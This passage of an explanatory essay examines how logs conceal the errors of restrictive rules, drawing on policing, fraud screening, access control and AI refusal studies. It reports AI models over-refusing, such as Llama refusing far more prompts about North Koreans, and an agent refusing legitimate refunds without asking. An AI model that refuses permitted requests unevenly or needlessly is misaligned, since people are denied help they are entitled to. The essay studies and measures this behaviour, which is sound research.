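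To measure the effect of race over all encounters, including unrecorded ones, a researcher would need only two more numbers: how many white and how many minority civilians the police saw. In the example, the effect would be 7 per cent minus 4 per cent, or 3 percentage points. Counts are enough because the missing outcomes are known, since there can be no violence during a stop that did not happen. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) therefore classes the stop as a "necessary condition mediator", a step without which the outcome cannot occur. Counts would not be enough for the shop with the 30-day refund rule, because the number of late customers would not show how any of their refunds would have turned out.

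For traffic stops, Knox and colleagues propose getting the counts from highway speed cameras. Researchers would take a random sample of passing cars, read their number plates and look up which ones the police stopped. The sample would include drivers whom officers saw but did not stop. It would not show the effect of earlier decisions about which roads or neighbourhoods to patrol, which the method deliberately holds fixed.

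### Judging only the cases on record

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that researchers can still measure some discrimination from filtered records. Their main example has two decision-makers. A police officer decides whether to arrest someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads the report and decides whether to press charges. The officer may have discriminated. But the arrest happens before the prosecutor learns the person's race, so the prosecutor's view of that person's race can't have affected who was arrested. A researcher can then ask how the prosecutor would have treated the same files with a different race written on them:

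$$\text{SATE}_M = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(b) - Y(w) \mid M = 1\,].$$

Here $Y(b)$ and $Y(w)$ are the charging decisions the prosecutor would make if they believed the person was Black or white, and $M = 1$ restricts the average to people who were arrested.

To estimate this from records, the researcher needs a condition called *subset ignorability*. Among arrested people with the same recorded features, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to the decisions the prosecutor would make if the person were described as Black or as white. In practice, the researcher must have all the relevant information the prosecutor used. The condition would fail if prosecutors read witness statements that the researcher lacked and those statements were more common in white people's cases. The records must also include both Black and white people for each kind of case so that the researcher can compare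 them.

Gaebler and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which officers discriminate in their arrests. A researcher can accurately estimate discrimination by the prosecutor with the officers' reports, but generally not without them. They also apply the method to charging decisions in about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county. They don't claim to measure discrimination in the arrests themselves, or in how officers described what they saw.

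*Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), by Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, replies to the first version of this argument. They consider an ideal experiment in which chance decides whether an officer meets a white or a minority civilian. If the officer stops white people only for assault but minority civilians for jaywalking as well, the two sets of recorded stops differ even though the encounters didn't. Subset ignorability then requires officers to be equally violent towards jaywalkers and people committing assault. Outside an experiment, the encounters may also differ in ways the researcher can't see. Knox and colleagues prove that subset ignorability can then hold only if the bias from those differences exactly cancels the bias from selection. They call this a "knife-edge" condition, since a small change would break it, and argue that researchers should report a range of possible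 effects instead.

On police violence, the reply is persuasive. The same officer usually decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and carries the same suspicion from one decision to the next. No record lets a researcher hold that suspicion constant. In a later version of their framework, Gaebler and colleagues call it "challenging" to measure discrimination by a single decision-maker, and in the use of force specifically. But their argument is sound for a prosecutor who decides from a file, provided that the researcher has the same file. Knox and colleagues also credit them with stating an assumption that researchers in this field often leave unstated.

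AI agents may meet the prosecutor's condition more often than people do. The shop's refund agent sees the customer's messages, the order and its own instructions, and a developer can store all of them. A reviewer could then test whether the agent treats customers who write in poor English worse than others making the same request. The log would be enough for that comparison even if the web form had already turned away many customers. It would not show whether the form had turned away the right customers, because the agent's decisions about the remaining customers don't depend on what happened to those turned away.

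Later police research has tried to work around the filter. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) re-examines New York using data on people's movements, and tests how much its results depend on its assumptions. Other researchers compare officers who handle similar situations differently. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) combine two older tests, which compare how often officials make a decision about each group and how often those decisions succeed. Either test alone can indicate discrimination where there is none. Gaebler and Goel prove that at least one of the two must be correct under an assumption that held approximately in the data they examined, so a researcher can trust the result when both agree. Applied to 2.8 million police stops in California, the combined test found widespread racial discrimination. Gaebler and Goel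 had also both worked on the 2020 framework, so the dispute was about what stop records can prove rather than whether the police discriminate.

### Access requests

Software in large organisations also filters requests, checking whether each employee may open a given file or use a given system. Over the years people join, leave and change departments, and administrators add permissions one at a time until nobody can say what the rules are. *Policy mining* is a way to recover those rules. An algorithm takes a record of who has permission to do what, or a log of past requests, and produces a short set of rules that fits it.

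To be useful, the rules must also cover requests that aren't in the log. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (Cotrini, Corinzia and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a university computer room. If most students have asked to enter it and received permission, the rule should admit all students, including those who never asked. The algorithm must therefore estimate which requests missing from the log resemble the recorded ones.

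Xu and Stoller (2018), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, show how an algorithm can make this guess. Their logs list operations that users carried out, and so give only a lower bound on what users may do. A permission that nobody has used looks the same as one that doesn't exist. They score a proposed policy $\pi$ against a log $L$ by adding up three costs:

$$Q(\pi, L) = \text{complexity}(\pi) + w_o \, \frac{\text{permissions in } \pi \text{ but not in } L}{\text{number of users}} + w_u \, (\text{permissions in } L \text{ but not in } \pi).$$

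The weights $w_o$ and $w_u$ set how much each kind of mismatch matters, and the last term gives more weight to frequently used permissions. The middle term penalizes permissions that the policy grants but the log lacks. The algorithm still includes them if a broader rule is simpler or covers more of the log.

Suppose the shop used this score to rebuild its refund policy from its payments. They were all made within 30 days of the sale, so a rule that permits refunds for 30 days covers them all. Adding an exception for recalled products would make the policy more complex and grant refunds that aren't in the log, without covering any more payments, so the score would be worse whatever positive weights it used. This isn't a fault in the method, because mining is meant to reproduce the permissions in force, but the mined policy will usually have the same gaps as the old one.

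Cotrini and colleagues built a general method for making such algorithms and tested it on several kinds of data, including four logs of access requests that Amazon had released for a competition in 2013. These logs were very sparse, containing barely 7 per cent of all possible requests. For an organisation with 1,000 users and 100 permissions, that would be about 7,000 of the 100,000 possible pairs. The mined policies correctly authorised at least 40 per cent of future requests on every Amazon log and 80 per cent on some, and authorised fewer than 5 per cent of the requests they should have refused. On most of the other kinds of data, they correctly authorised at least 80 per cent of future requests. The researchers attribute the weaker results to the sparse logs.

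They conclude that nobody can expect an algorithm to work out all the permissions from logs like these. The algorithm still saves much of the work, but an administrator who knows what the permissions are for must review the mined policy and decide how it should treat groups of requests that the log represents poorly. They give this as a reason for keeping mined policies simple enough for a person to read.

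Most of the missing 93 per cent are probably requests that nobody wanted to make, not blocked cases. An accountant who never asks to open the warehouse's shift plan may have no use for it. But someone who needs a file and knows that the system will refuse never asks either. The log looks the same in both situations, so it cannot show which requests were deterred.

Logs are better at showing excessive permissions than missing ones. Cotrini and colleagues suggest comparing the mined policy with the current one to find permissions that users hold but don't exercise, which an administrator can inspect and perhaps withdraw. Finding permissions that users need but lack is harder, unless the system also records the requests it refuses. An unused permission may still be necessary, since people rarely use those intended for emergencies.

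### AI refusals

In research on language models, the filtering often happens during analysis. A *refusal* is a reply in which a model declines a request, such as "I can't assist with that." Researchers who test models for social bias commonly discard refusals before scoring the remaining answers, because a refusal contains little to score. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) examined what this step removes.

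The study used two sets of 360 responses each. The first set came from 60 prompts about a person who was either American or North Korean and had a current or past mental health condition. The prompts covered five social situations, such as renting this person a room or working alongside them, and asked the model how it would feel. Each prompt had two versions, with the answer scale reversed in one, and three models answered both. The prompts for the second set had the same structure but asked what the model would do, for instance about housing assistance or assigning tasks at work. The models were small versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

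The filter flagged answers that were very short or contained phrases such as "I cannot". After checking by hand, the researchers confirmed 63 refusals in the first set and counted 91 in the second. All 154 came from Llama 3.1. In the first set, Llama refused 43 of 60 North Korean prompts and 20 of 60 American ones, a ratio of 2.15. In the second, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60, a ratio of 1.76. An analyst who discarded the refusals would have missed this difference.

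Small details of the filter affected the result. Twenty of Llama's refusals of North Korean prompts contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one, so the original search missed them. Without a correction, the filter would have counted them as ordinary answers, and the second ratio would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

Kashif and colleagues then asked whether it would be enough to put the refusals back. They scored all the responses with seven instruments. Two were word lists, Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex, and one was toxic-bert, a program trained to recognise toxic comments. The other four were language models that judged whether a response was biased. None identified the difference in refusals, and several reported less bias than before:

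| Instrument | Set | Refusals left out | Refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | First | 2.16 | 1.95 |
| Bias-Lexicon | Second | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama judge | First | 2.38 | 2.03 |
| Llama judge | Second | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | First | 4.96 | 3.78 |

Each figure is the North Korean score or flag rate divided by the American one, so a figure above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans. The Mistral judge flagged nothing in the second set.

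The figures fall because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so these instruments usually count it as an unbiased answer. A model that refuses more often to discuss a group therefore appears less biased towards that group. In the first set, the three models together gave 137 answers about North Koreans and 160 about Americans. Adding the 43 refusals about North Koreans and the 20 about Americans as unbiased answers dilutes the North Korean rate more. If the Llama judge had counted every refusal as unbiased, its ratio would have fallen from 2.38 to 2.04. It actually flagged nine of the 63 refusals, and the ratio fell to 2.03.

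Only HurtLex's ratio rose, from 0.79 to 1.18 in the first set and from 0.92 to 1.50 in the second. It rose because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and the list of hurtful words included "can". Without that entry, the ratios were 0.77 and 0.97. Toxic-bert flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most responses, whether or not they were refusals.

According to Kashif and colleagues, a better judge would not solve the problem, because each instrument assesses one response at a time. In 10 of the 17 refusals that the Llama judge flagged, its explanation named the refusal as a harm. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals of American prompts, and it could not compare how often each group was refused. Detecting unequal refusal requires counting refusals for both groups, so the researchers recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in the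 answers. They also suggest a separate category for answers that open with a disclaimer, which were more common for American prompts (28 of 160 answers, against 8 of 137).

The experiment shows that this kind of test can miss a large difference in treatment, but not how often that happens. All the refusals came from one small model, and the researchers make no claim about the largest current systems. But they cite independent work that found uneven refusals by the same model, and an earlier study in which Llama 2 refused harmless prompts containing names associated with Muslims far more often than those containing names associated with white people. In the comparison of nationalities, Llama may have been reacting to sanctions against North Korea rather than to the nationality of the person described.

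The ratios also don't show which refusals were mistakes. Llama might have been wrong to refuse the North Korean prompts, or wrong to answer some of the American ones. To decide, someone has to read the requests and know how the model should respond.

### When a reviewer can read the refusals

The refusals in this experiment were easy to recover because the researchers had kept them. An AI company could keep its own refusals too, which is a serious objection to the claim that logs hide a restrictive rule's errors. If the log contains the full text of each refused request, a reviewer can judge whether the refusal was right without knowing what would have happened if the model had answered. For example, refusing to help with an ordinary job application is a mistake whatever the applicant would have done with the help.

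The objection is correct for many rules that govern AI systems. It does not contradict the proof about two worlds with identical logs, because the reviewer knows what the rule is for, which the log doesn't record. But it makes that proof less worrying in practice. Tamkin and colleagues did something close to this in 2024, when they used Clio to check Anthropic's safety classifiers. *Policy Maps* (2024) describes a similar tool for writing rules, which lets practitioners survey a model's recorded inputs and outputs, mark out groups of cases and write if-then rules for them. OpenAI's later studies of ChatGPT use are much larger, but they too can include only messages that people sent.

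Reading a random sample of refusals is often enough to find a gap. If one refusal in ten concerns a recalled product, a sample of 30 will include at least one such case about 96 per cent of the time. But if only one in a thousand does, a sample of 300 will include none about 74 per cent of the time. A reviewer can improve her chances by searching for words such as "recall" or "unsafe", but only if she already suspects what the gap is.

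Reading works best when the request itself contains the facts needed to decide it. It is much less useful when the right decision depends on a later event, such as whether a borrower repays. A reader can then make an informed guess but cannot confirm it from the log.

The stored record may also leave out details a reviewer needs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) discusses records that don't contain enough to decide whether an agent complied with its rules. If the shop kept only an order number and the code "over 30 days", a reviewer could not tell whether the agent had counted from the order or the delivery, or whether the customer had described a broken handle. She could use the order number to find the product and check it against a list of recalls, but nothing in the record would point to an exception that depended on the customer's circumstances.

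Even a complete transcript can lack the decisive fact, because the rule affects what the agent asks. Suppose a customer missed a 30-day deadline because they spent three weeks in hospital. An agent that isn't allowed to pay late requests has no reason to ask why this one is late, so it refuses after the first message. The reviewer then reads a short, polite and apparently correct refusal. If the policy had allowed exceptions for illness, the agent would have asked, and the log would have contained the answer.

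None of this helps with truncated cases, such as the 350 late customers in the refund example whose requests never reached the agent. A tester could submit a request for a recalled kettle through the shop's web form and see it fail, but that would be new evidence from outside the log. A reviewer also can't assume that the 50 stored requests are typical. Customers who know the rule may leave out the age of the purchase, describe their problem differently or not write at all. As people get to know a rule better, fewer of its mistakes will appear in the refusals a reviewer can read.

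## Letting some blocked cases through

An organisation can learn about the cases a rule blocks by deliberately letting a few through, or by looking for places where some already get through by chance. How much it can conclude depends on how these exceptions came about.

### One payment in twenty

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses. A model gives each payment a fraud score, and Stripe blocks those with high scores. If a payment goes through and the cardholder later disputes it, Stripe learns that it was probably fraudulent. Nobody disputes a blocked payment, so Stripe can't learn whether blocking it was right.

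In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk recorded in 2018, Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, describes how the company trained a fraud model and began blocking payments with it. A year later it trained another with the same features, algorithm and amount of data, and the new model did much worse. He says the drop was too large to be explained by fraudsters changing their methods. The old model had been blocking the fraud that the new one needed to learn from. In the abstract for an earlier talk, Manapat also says that if a model catches some kinds of fraud better than others, its successor will be biased towards the kinds the first model missed.

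Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, then wait to see which ones were disputed. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 out of a million payments score above 50, the cut-off for blocking. Stripe lets 5 per cent of them through, so each of these 5,000 payments represents 20 that scored above 50.

| Score | Payments | Outcome known | Fraudulent among these | Weight | Estimated fraud |
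|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The filter's *recall*, the share of all fraud that it identifies, is therefore about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 0.89. Its *precision*, the share of high-scoring payments that are fraudulent, is 80 per cent. The other 20 per cent, about 20,000 payments, are legitimate, but the rule would block them.

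If Stripe had blocked all 100,000 payments, it would have known that the filter missed 10,000 fraudulent ones, but not how many of the blocked payments were fraudulent. They could all have been fraudulent or all legitimate, so recall could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.91. With the sample, the estimate of 80,000 has a margin of error of about 1,100. The estimate uses the inverse-propensity weighting described earlier, which works here because the random exceptions gave each of these payments some chance of being allowed and some chance of being blocked.

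The same sample can test any number of alternative rules. In another of Manapat's examples, two of the payments let through score above 50. One is fraudulent, with a weight of five, and the other is legitimate, with a weight of four. Raising the cut-off to 62 would allow the legitimate payment and still block the fraudulent one. Stripe could work this out without running the new cut-off on live payments.

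Every exception costs money, since most payments with high scores are fraudulent. Manapat imagines a risk team with a monthly budget of $10,000 for fraud it deliberately lets through, and suggests spending most of it near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. Stripe might let through many payments with a score of 51 but only one in 10,000 with a score of 100. Each payment's weight is then one divided by its chance of getting through. Very small chances produce huge weights, which make the estimates unstable. When Stripe tracked its recall and precision over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a single payment with a huge weight entered or left the window.

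Sampling near the cut-off helps with adjusting a threshold but is a poor way to find a gap. A refund request for a recalled kettle on day 120 is far past the 30-day limit. If the retailer made exceptions only for requests from days 31 to 45, it would learn whether to extend the limit by two weeks but would probably miss the kettle case. To find cases that the rule's author didn't think of, it has to let through some of the requests that seem most obviously right to refuse.

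Retrying must also not improve a person's chance of getting through. A fraudster whose card fails will try it again, and if each attempt had its own 5 per cent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. Manapat solves this by deciding once for a whole checkout session. The retailer would likewise have to select customers at random rather than messages, or people would learn that asking again can work.

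Businesses that use Stripe can also write their own rules for blocking or allowing payments. According to Stripe's documentation, a business that wants to block more can look up past payments that match its proposed rule and see which ones customers disputed. If it wants to allow more, it can still look up the matching payments, but it can't find out which of the blocked ones would have been fraudulent. Stripe advises reading through the list and judging whether the payments look safe.

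### Fifty late refunds

The retailer with 10,000 refund requests knew of 180 wrong payments, but it didn't know how many of the 1,000 requests it refused for being late were wrongly refused, so its error rate could be between 1.8 and 11.8 per cent. Suppose it now draws 50 of the late requests at random, before anyone has read them, and gives them to an employee instead of the agent. She can ask why each request is late, check for recalls and have the product sent in. She finds that 10 of the 50 customers should get refunds.

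That is 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 33 per cent. If the same share holds for all 1,000 late requests, the rule gets about 200 of them wrong. Together with the 180 known errors, this makes about 380 in 10,000, or an overall error rate of 3.8 per cent. Given the confidence interval, the overall rate is between 2.9 and 5.1 per cent. Having a person decide 50 requests has narrowed the range for this rate from ten percentage points to about two. With 200 requests instead of 50, and the same share of errors, the interval for the late requests would shrink to about 15 to 26 per cent.

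The employee also learns what the errors are. Five of the ten might involve recalled products, and three might involve customers who were in hospital when the deadline passed, which the agent would never have asked about. But a sample of 50 will probably miss a rare gap, just as a small sample of stored refusals would.

Many companies already make exceptions, but rarely at random. A supervisor may pay a late customer who threatens to write to a newspaper. The shop then learns how that case turned out, but it can't tell how many quieter customers the case represents, because nobody knows how likely the supervisor was to give in. The retailer sets the odds of its own random draw, so it can estimate how many blocked cases each one it lets through represents.

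The estimate also depends on the employee's standards. If she believes the manufacturer is responsible for recalls, she will refuse those five customers and report an error rate of 10 per cent instead of 20. If she pays only the customers she thinks deserve it, the retailer won't find out whether a refund would have kept the others loyal, just as it couldn't under the rule. To measure loyalty, the retailer would have to pay a random group regardless of her opinion.

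### Strict and lenient judges

No court would release defendants at random to learn who returns, but some courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used this variation to study whether an algorithm could improve bail decisions despite the selective labels.

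*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduces a method for such data called *contraction*. Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 fail to return. An analyst uses an algorithm to rank the lenient judge's 900 by risk, then removes the 100 ranked riskiest. All 900 outcomes are on record, so she can count how many of those 100 failed to return. If 40 of them did, the remaining 800 include 95 failures, which is fewer than the strict judge's 110 for the same number of releases.

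The comparison is still valid even though the judges may have noticed things in court that the records leave out, such as a defendant's manner, because random assignment gave both judges similar defendants. Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

The two judges' figures also give some information about wrongful refusals. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, her 100 extra releases account for 25 extra failures, so three quarters of the people only the strict judge would detain would have come back. But the data don't show what would have happened to the 100 people even the lenient judge detained. Contraction has the same limit, because it can make the lenient judge's decisions stricter but not more lenient.

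In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, following the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They also considered that judges might care about something the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime in particular. No court had tried the policy.

### Officers who make the most arrests

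Knox, Lowe and Mummolo had to take the crucial number from other studies when they corrected New York's stop records for the people officers had not stopped. Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, estimate a similar number from differences between officers. Their records of arrests, uses of force and work shifts in Chicago and Seattle cover 134,361 arrests by just under 5,000 officers. The shift records matter because they include days when an officer arrested nobody.

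Many people a colleague would have arrested are missing from the arrest records of an officer who makes few arrests. The officers who make the most arrests miss the fewest of these people. If they arrest everyone any colleague would arrest, their arrests show what the whole group of *potential arrestees* looks like.

Goncalves and colleagues calculated how many arrests each officer made per shift, adjusting for where and when the officer worked, and then compared the people arrested by more and less active officers. Black civilians made up 56 per cent of all arrestees, but their share fell as officers' arrest rates rose. It was about 49 per cent for the most active 1 per cent of officers, which is the estimate of the Black share of potential arrestees. Officers who are more selective therefore arrest Black civilians disproportionately often.

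With $\pi_s$ for the Black share of arrestees and $\pi$ for the Black share of potential arrestees, the share of Black arrests that would disappear if officers arrested Black potential arrestees at the same rate as others is

$$1 - \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-\pi_s}{\pi_s} \approx 0.24.$$

Police used force in 2.3 per cent of arrests of civilians who were not Black, and the rate for Black civilians was 0.55 percentage points higher. The correction adds 0.24 times 2.3, or about 0.55 points, to that difference, which doubles it to 1.1 points. This correction has the same form as the one for racial stops, with 0.24 in place of $\rho$.

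The method needs two assumptions. Officers on the same assignment must come across the same potential arrestees, and the most active officers must be willing to arrest anyone a colleague would arrest. If both hold, the arrests of an officer who makes 99 per cent as many as the most active one must have a similar racial mix, which can be checked against the data. Goncalves and colleagues found no significant violation, which is mildly reassuring, though a test of this kind can miss real ones. Other ways of defining the most active officers and handling measurement error gave corrected disparities from about 0.76 to 1.6 points, all larger than the uncorrected 0.55.

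About 70 per cent of the corrected disparity remained between people of the same sex and age arrested for the same type of offence. The researchers take this as a sign that discrimination plays an important part, but these people may still differ in other ways. The researchers also applied their estimate to Fryer's study, assuming that arrests there were similarly selective. The correction weakened but did not reverse his finding that officers were, if anything, less likely to shoot Black civilians.

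This method would miss the bias if, for some offence, every officer arrested Black civilians and no officer arrested white ones. The most active officers' arrests would have the same bias as everyone else's, and the white offenders would not count as potential arrestees. Goncalves and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and offer evidence against it in their two cities. In a shop where every clerk follows the 30-day rule, the same problem is certain to occur, because there is no lenient clerk to compare with the others.

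### Models that refuse only sometimes

A language model's output is usually partly random, so it may refuse a request from one user and answer the same request from another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, treats this as a natural experiment to study whether refusals drive users away. The data cover 15 models and come from two large collections of real conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

For each conversation, a separate model judged whether the first reply was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev kept only prompts that a moderation program rated as at least slightly risky, because refusals are concentrated there. In one pair, two users made identical requests for a gangster's speech that was "a little more violent". The model refused one user, who left, and answered the other, who continued the conversation.

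Exact duplicates are too rare to rely on alone. The main estimate uses every prompt in the risky group and adjusts for each prompt's wording and risk score by predicting how likely the model was to refuse it and how likely the user was to continue. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the reply, so the adjustment can make a large difference. Before adjustment, users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal. With the adjustment, they were only about 3 points less likely.

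Kireyev examined 19 combinations of a model and a set of conversations, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, refusals significantly reduced the share of users who continued, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. In the other six, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The effect also depended on who was asking. With the same version of GPT-4o, refusals reduced the share by 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

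Llama-2-13b-chat, one of the excluded models, refused 68 per cent of the risky prompts. Its estimated chance of refusing was above 90 per cent for nearly half of the risky prompts, so there were too few answered prompts to compare with the refused ones. Kireyev points out that logs may be least useful for the models whose refusals an operator would most like to check.

Two prompts that look alike may still differ in a way that affects whether the model refuses but isn't covered by the adjustment. In six of the 13 cells, a hidden difference would have overturned the result only if it more than tripled the odds of a refusal. In the other seven, a smaller effect would have been enough.

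Even a perfect estimate would measure only how refusals affect engagement, not whether they were right. A user who leaves after a refusal may have wanted help threatening a neighbour, in which case his departure is no loss. A user who stays may still be dissatisfied. In one cell for GPT-3.5-turbo, refused users appeared more likely to continue, though the estimate was very uncertain. Of the messages they sent that contained text, 78 per cent repeated the refused request or pushed it further.

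The same conversations could help to answer the other question. When a model has refused one prompt and answered a nearly identical one, a reviewer can judge whether the answer was harmful. This gives her evidence about the refusal, but only for the kinds of request that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers. If the shop states its 30-day rule in the agent's instructions, the agent may occasionally fail to apply it and pay, which would give her a few such cases, but there won't be any if the web form checks the date.

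### Switching the rule off

Another approach is to run the same system with and without the rule. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials of 100,000 users each on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. In each trial, half the users saw their neighbours' offensive posts or comments as usual, and a filter hid them from the other half.

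In the first trial, in 2022, the filter could hide a comment only after somebody had reported it. By then many people had already read it, so views of offensive comments fell by only 12 per cent. In the second, which began in November 2023, a program scored posts and comments for toxicity almost as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95 per cent. The filter did not significantly change how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how much offensive content they produced in either trial. The only other difference was that the comments people saw in the second trial were slightly less toxic on average.

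Without the unfiltered group, Nextdoor's log would have shown steady activity under the filter, but not whether activity would have been higher or lower without it. The finding could reassure a platform that fears that filtering will drive users away.

Grüning and Katsaros conclude that hiding content without telling anyone does not change behaviour, and that the second trial rules out a weak filter as the explanation. This conclusion warrants caution for two reasons. First, by the study's averages, only about one in 1,700 post views in the second trial's unfiltered group was of an offensive post, so even a nearly perfect filter changed very little of what most people saw. Second, the filter hid offensive posts only from some viewers. The people who posted them still reached everyone in the unfiltered group, and might have behaved differently if the whole neighbourhood had stopped responding.

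The trials also don't show whether the filter hid the right posts. To find out, someone would have to read the posts above the threshold, which half the users could still see, and decide which ones deserved hiding.

Comparing policies is easier when there are no users to harm. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents, language models equipped to write and run software, on 89 tasks in isolated environments. Each agent tried every task three times under each of three policies. The first policy let agents do anything. The second took away administrator rights. The third also restricted internet access to an approved list of sites and made most of the file system read-only, as a security-conscious company might.

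Under the strictest policy, the agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 per cent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success and the largest increase in cost. With three attempts per task, the small differences between agents mean little, but all twelve solved fewer tasks and cost more to run.

Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible because the policy forbade something the task required. The researchers had a solution that worked within the policy for each of the other 82, but the agents' overall success rate on those tasks still fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent.

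The failures would have been hard to trace to the policy from a log alone. The agents rarely gave up when the policy blocked them. The share of attempts that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 per cent, while more attempts ran out of time or ended with a wrong solution. A manager reading those records might conclude that the agents were slow or careless. Even on the seven impossible tasks, about a third of the attempts had no record of the policy denying an action.

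Some of the measured loss came from the tests themselves. On one task, the checking program looked for a tool in a location that the strict policy had made read-only. Agents installed the tool elsewhere, so the program failed all 36 attempts. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected the check, 29 of the attempts passed.

The experiment measured how much the restrictions reduced the success rate, but not what they prevent. A ten-point drop in success doesn't show that a policy is too strict unless one also knows how many attacks or accidents would have occurred without it.

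### Harms and people out of reach

The 30-day rule involves no lenient judges or random refusals, so the retailer has to create its own exceptions. It can afford to, because a mistaken refund costs no more than the price of a kettle. Stripe's losses are larger but still only financial. Nobody could justify answering one in twenty requests for help making a dangerous virus in order to learn how many of the people asking were harmless. Kireyev notes that even ordinary experiments with refusal policies mean deliberately answering risky prompts. Companies that rent a model from another provider often can't run these experiments, because they don't control what the model refuses.

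A small experiment can also miss rare disasters. Suppose one in 10,000 refused requests would lead to a catastrophe if answered. A company that answered 1,000 of them would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no catastrophe, and the refusals would then look needlessly strict. Having an expert read a random sample of the refusals is safer, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the requests had been answered.

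Exceptions also miss people who give up before asking. In the small shop's year, 250 of the 400 late customers read the refund terms and gave up. If the shop picks its exceptions from the requests that reach the agent, it can learn about the 50 customers who wrote. If it also lets some old purchase dates through the web form, it can learn about the 100 who tried there. Neither sample represents the 250, who may have had weaker claims than the others or less patience.

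To reach customers deterred by the rule, the shop would have to vary it before they decide whether to ask. It could print an exception for recalled products on a random half of its receipts, then compare how many late requests came from each half and how many deserved a refund. The extra requests would come from people the old wording would have put off. But the shop would still hear only from customers who read their receipts and knew about the recall.

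## Test cases and complaints: evidence from outside the log

A retailer that lets some late requests through still has to wait for a customer whose problem exposes the gap. A tester can instead write a request from a customer who wants a refund for a kettle bought 120 days ago and since recalled by the manufacturer. She also records that the agent should grant the refund. If the agent refuses, she has found the gap without the shop paying out any money.

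A constructed test like this supplies both a blocked case and a judgement about it. It can't fully replace a real exception, because it doesn't show whether a decision would lose a real customer's loyalty or how many people the gap affects. The tester also has to think of the case, so it matters where she gets her ideas.

### Where test cases come from

The easiest source of test cases is the log. The shop could save 500 past requests and run them again whenever it changes the agent. This would catch a new version that started refusing on-time refunds, but it would include none of the 350 late customers who never reached the agent. The 50 who did reach it could even make the test worse, because if the shop treats the old decisions as correct, an agent that rightly pays for a recalled kettle will fail.

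A tester can also work from the text of the policy. *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) describes a way to do this for any published rulebook. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including financial regulations and the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their own models. Three language models voted on which obligations an AI system could keep or break in a single response, and 489 passed. For each rule it tests, the method generates four prompts: a direct request, the same matter inside a scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to pressure the model. Another language model judges the replies. The method can therefore test a rule even if no user has raised the matter before.

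For the shop, such a test would include a customer who asks for a refund on day 31 and another who pleads for one on day 120. The test would cover late requests, but the 30-day rule would also determine the expected answers, so the agent would pass by refusing. Passing would therefore show only that the agent obeys the rule. Rhodes and Singer found a related fault in their own method. When it extracted a rule, it sometimes kept the prohibition and dropped the exception, so a system that correctly applied the exception would count as breaking the rule.

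Their selection step also missed some rules. A human expert reviewed 18 passages from the two companies' specifications that the language models had rejected, and thought ten of them did bind an AI system. Many passages in these documents describe how the assistant behaves without being phrased as rules.

Sometimes there is no complete text to work from, because a model learned its limits in training. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models to state their own rules for 45 kinds of harmful request. All four gave the same type of rule for only five of the 45, and o4-mini gave no testable rule for 13.

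The tester needs to know something that isn't in the policy to write "pay" as the expected answer for the kettle. She could get it from recall notices, consumer law or a colleague who repairs appliances. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used this kind of knowledge to test how language models respond to biological research. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts, and each set applied the same protein-design task to three targets. In one set, the targets are an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. The researchers took the targets from public databases and graded their risk mainly by official lists, so their choice of cases didn't depend on what any company's users had asked.

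### Sending hate speech to an empty channel

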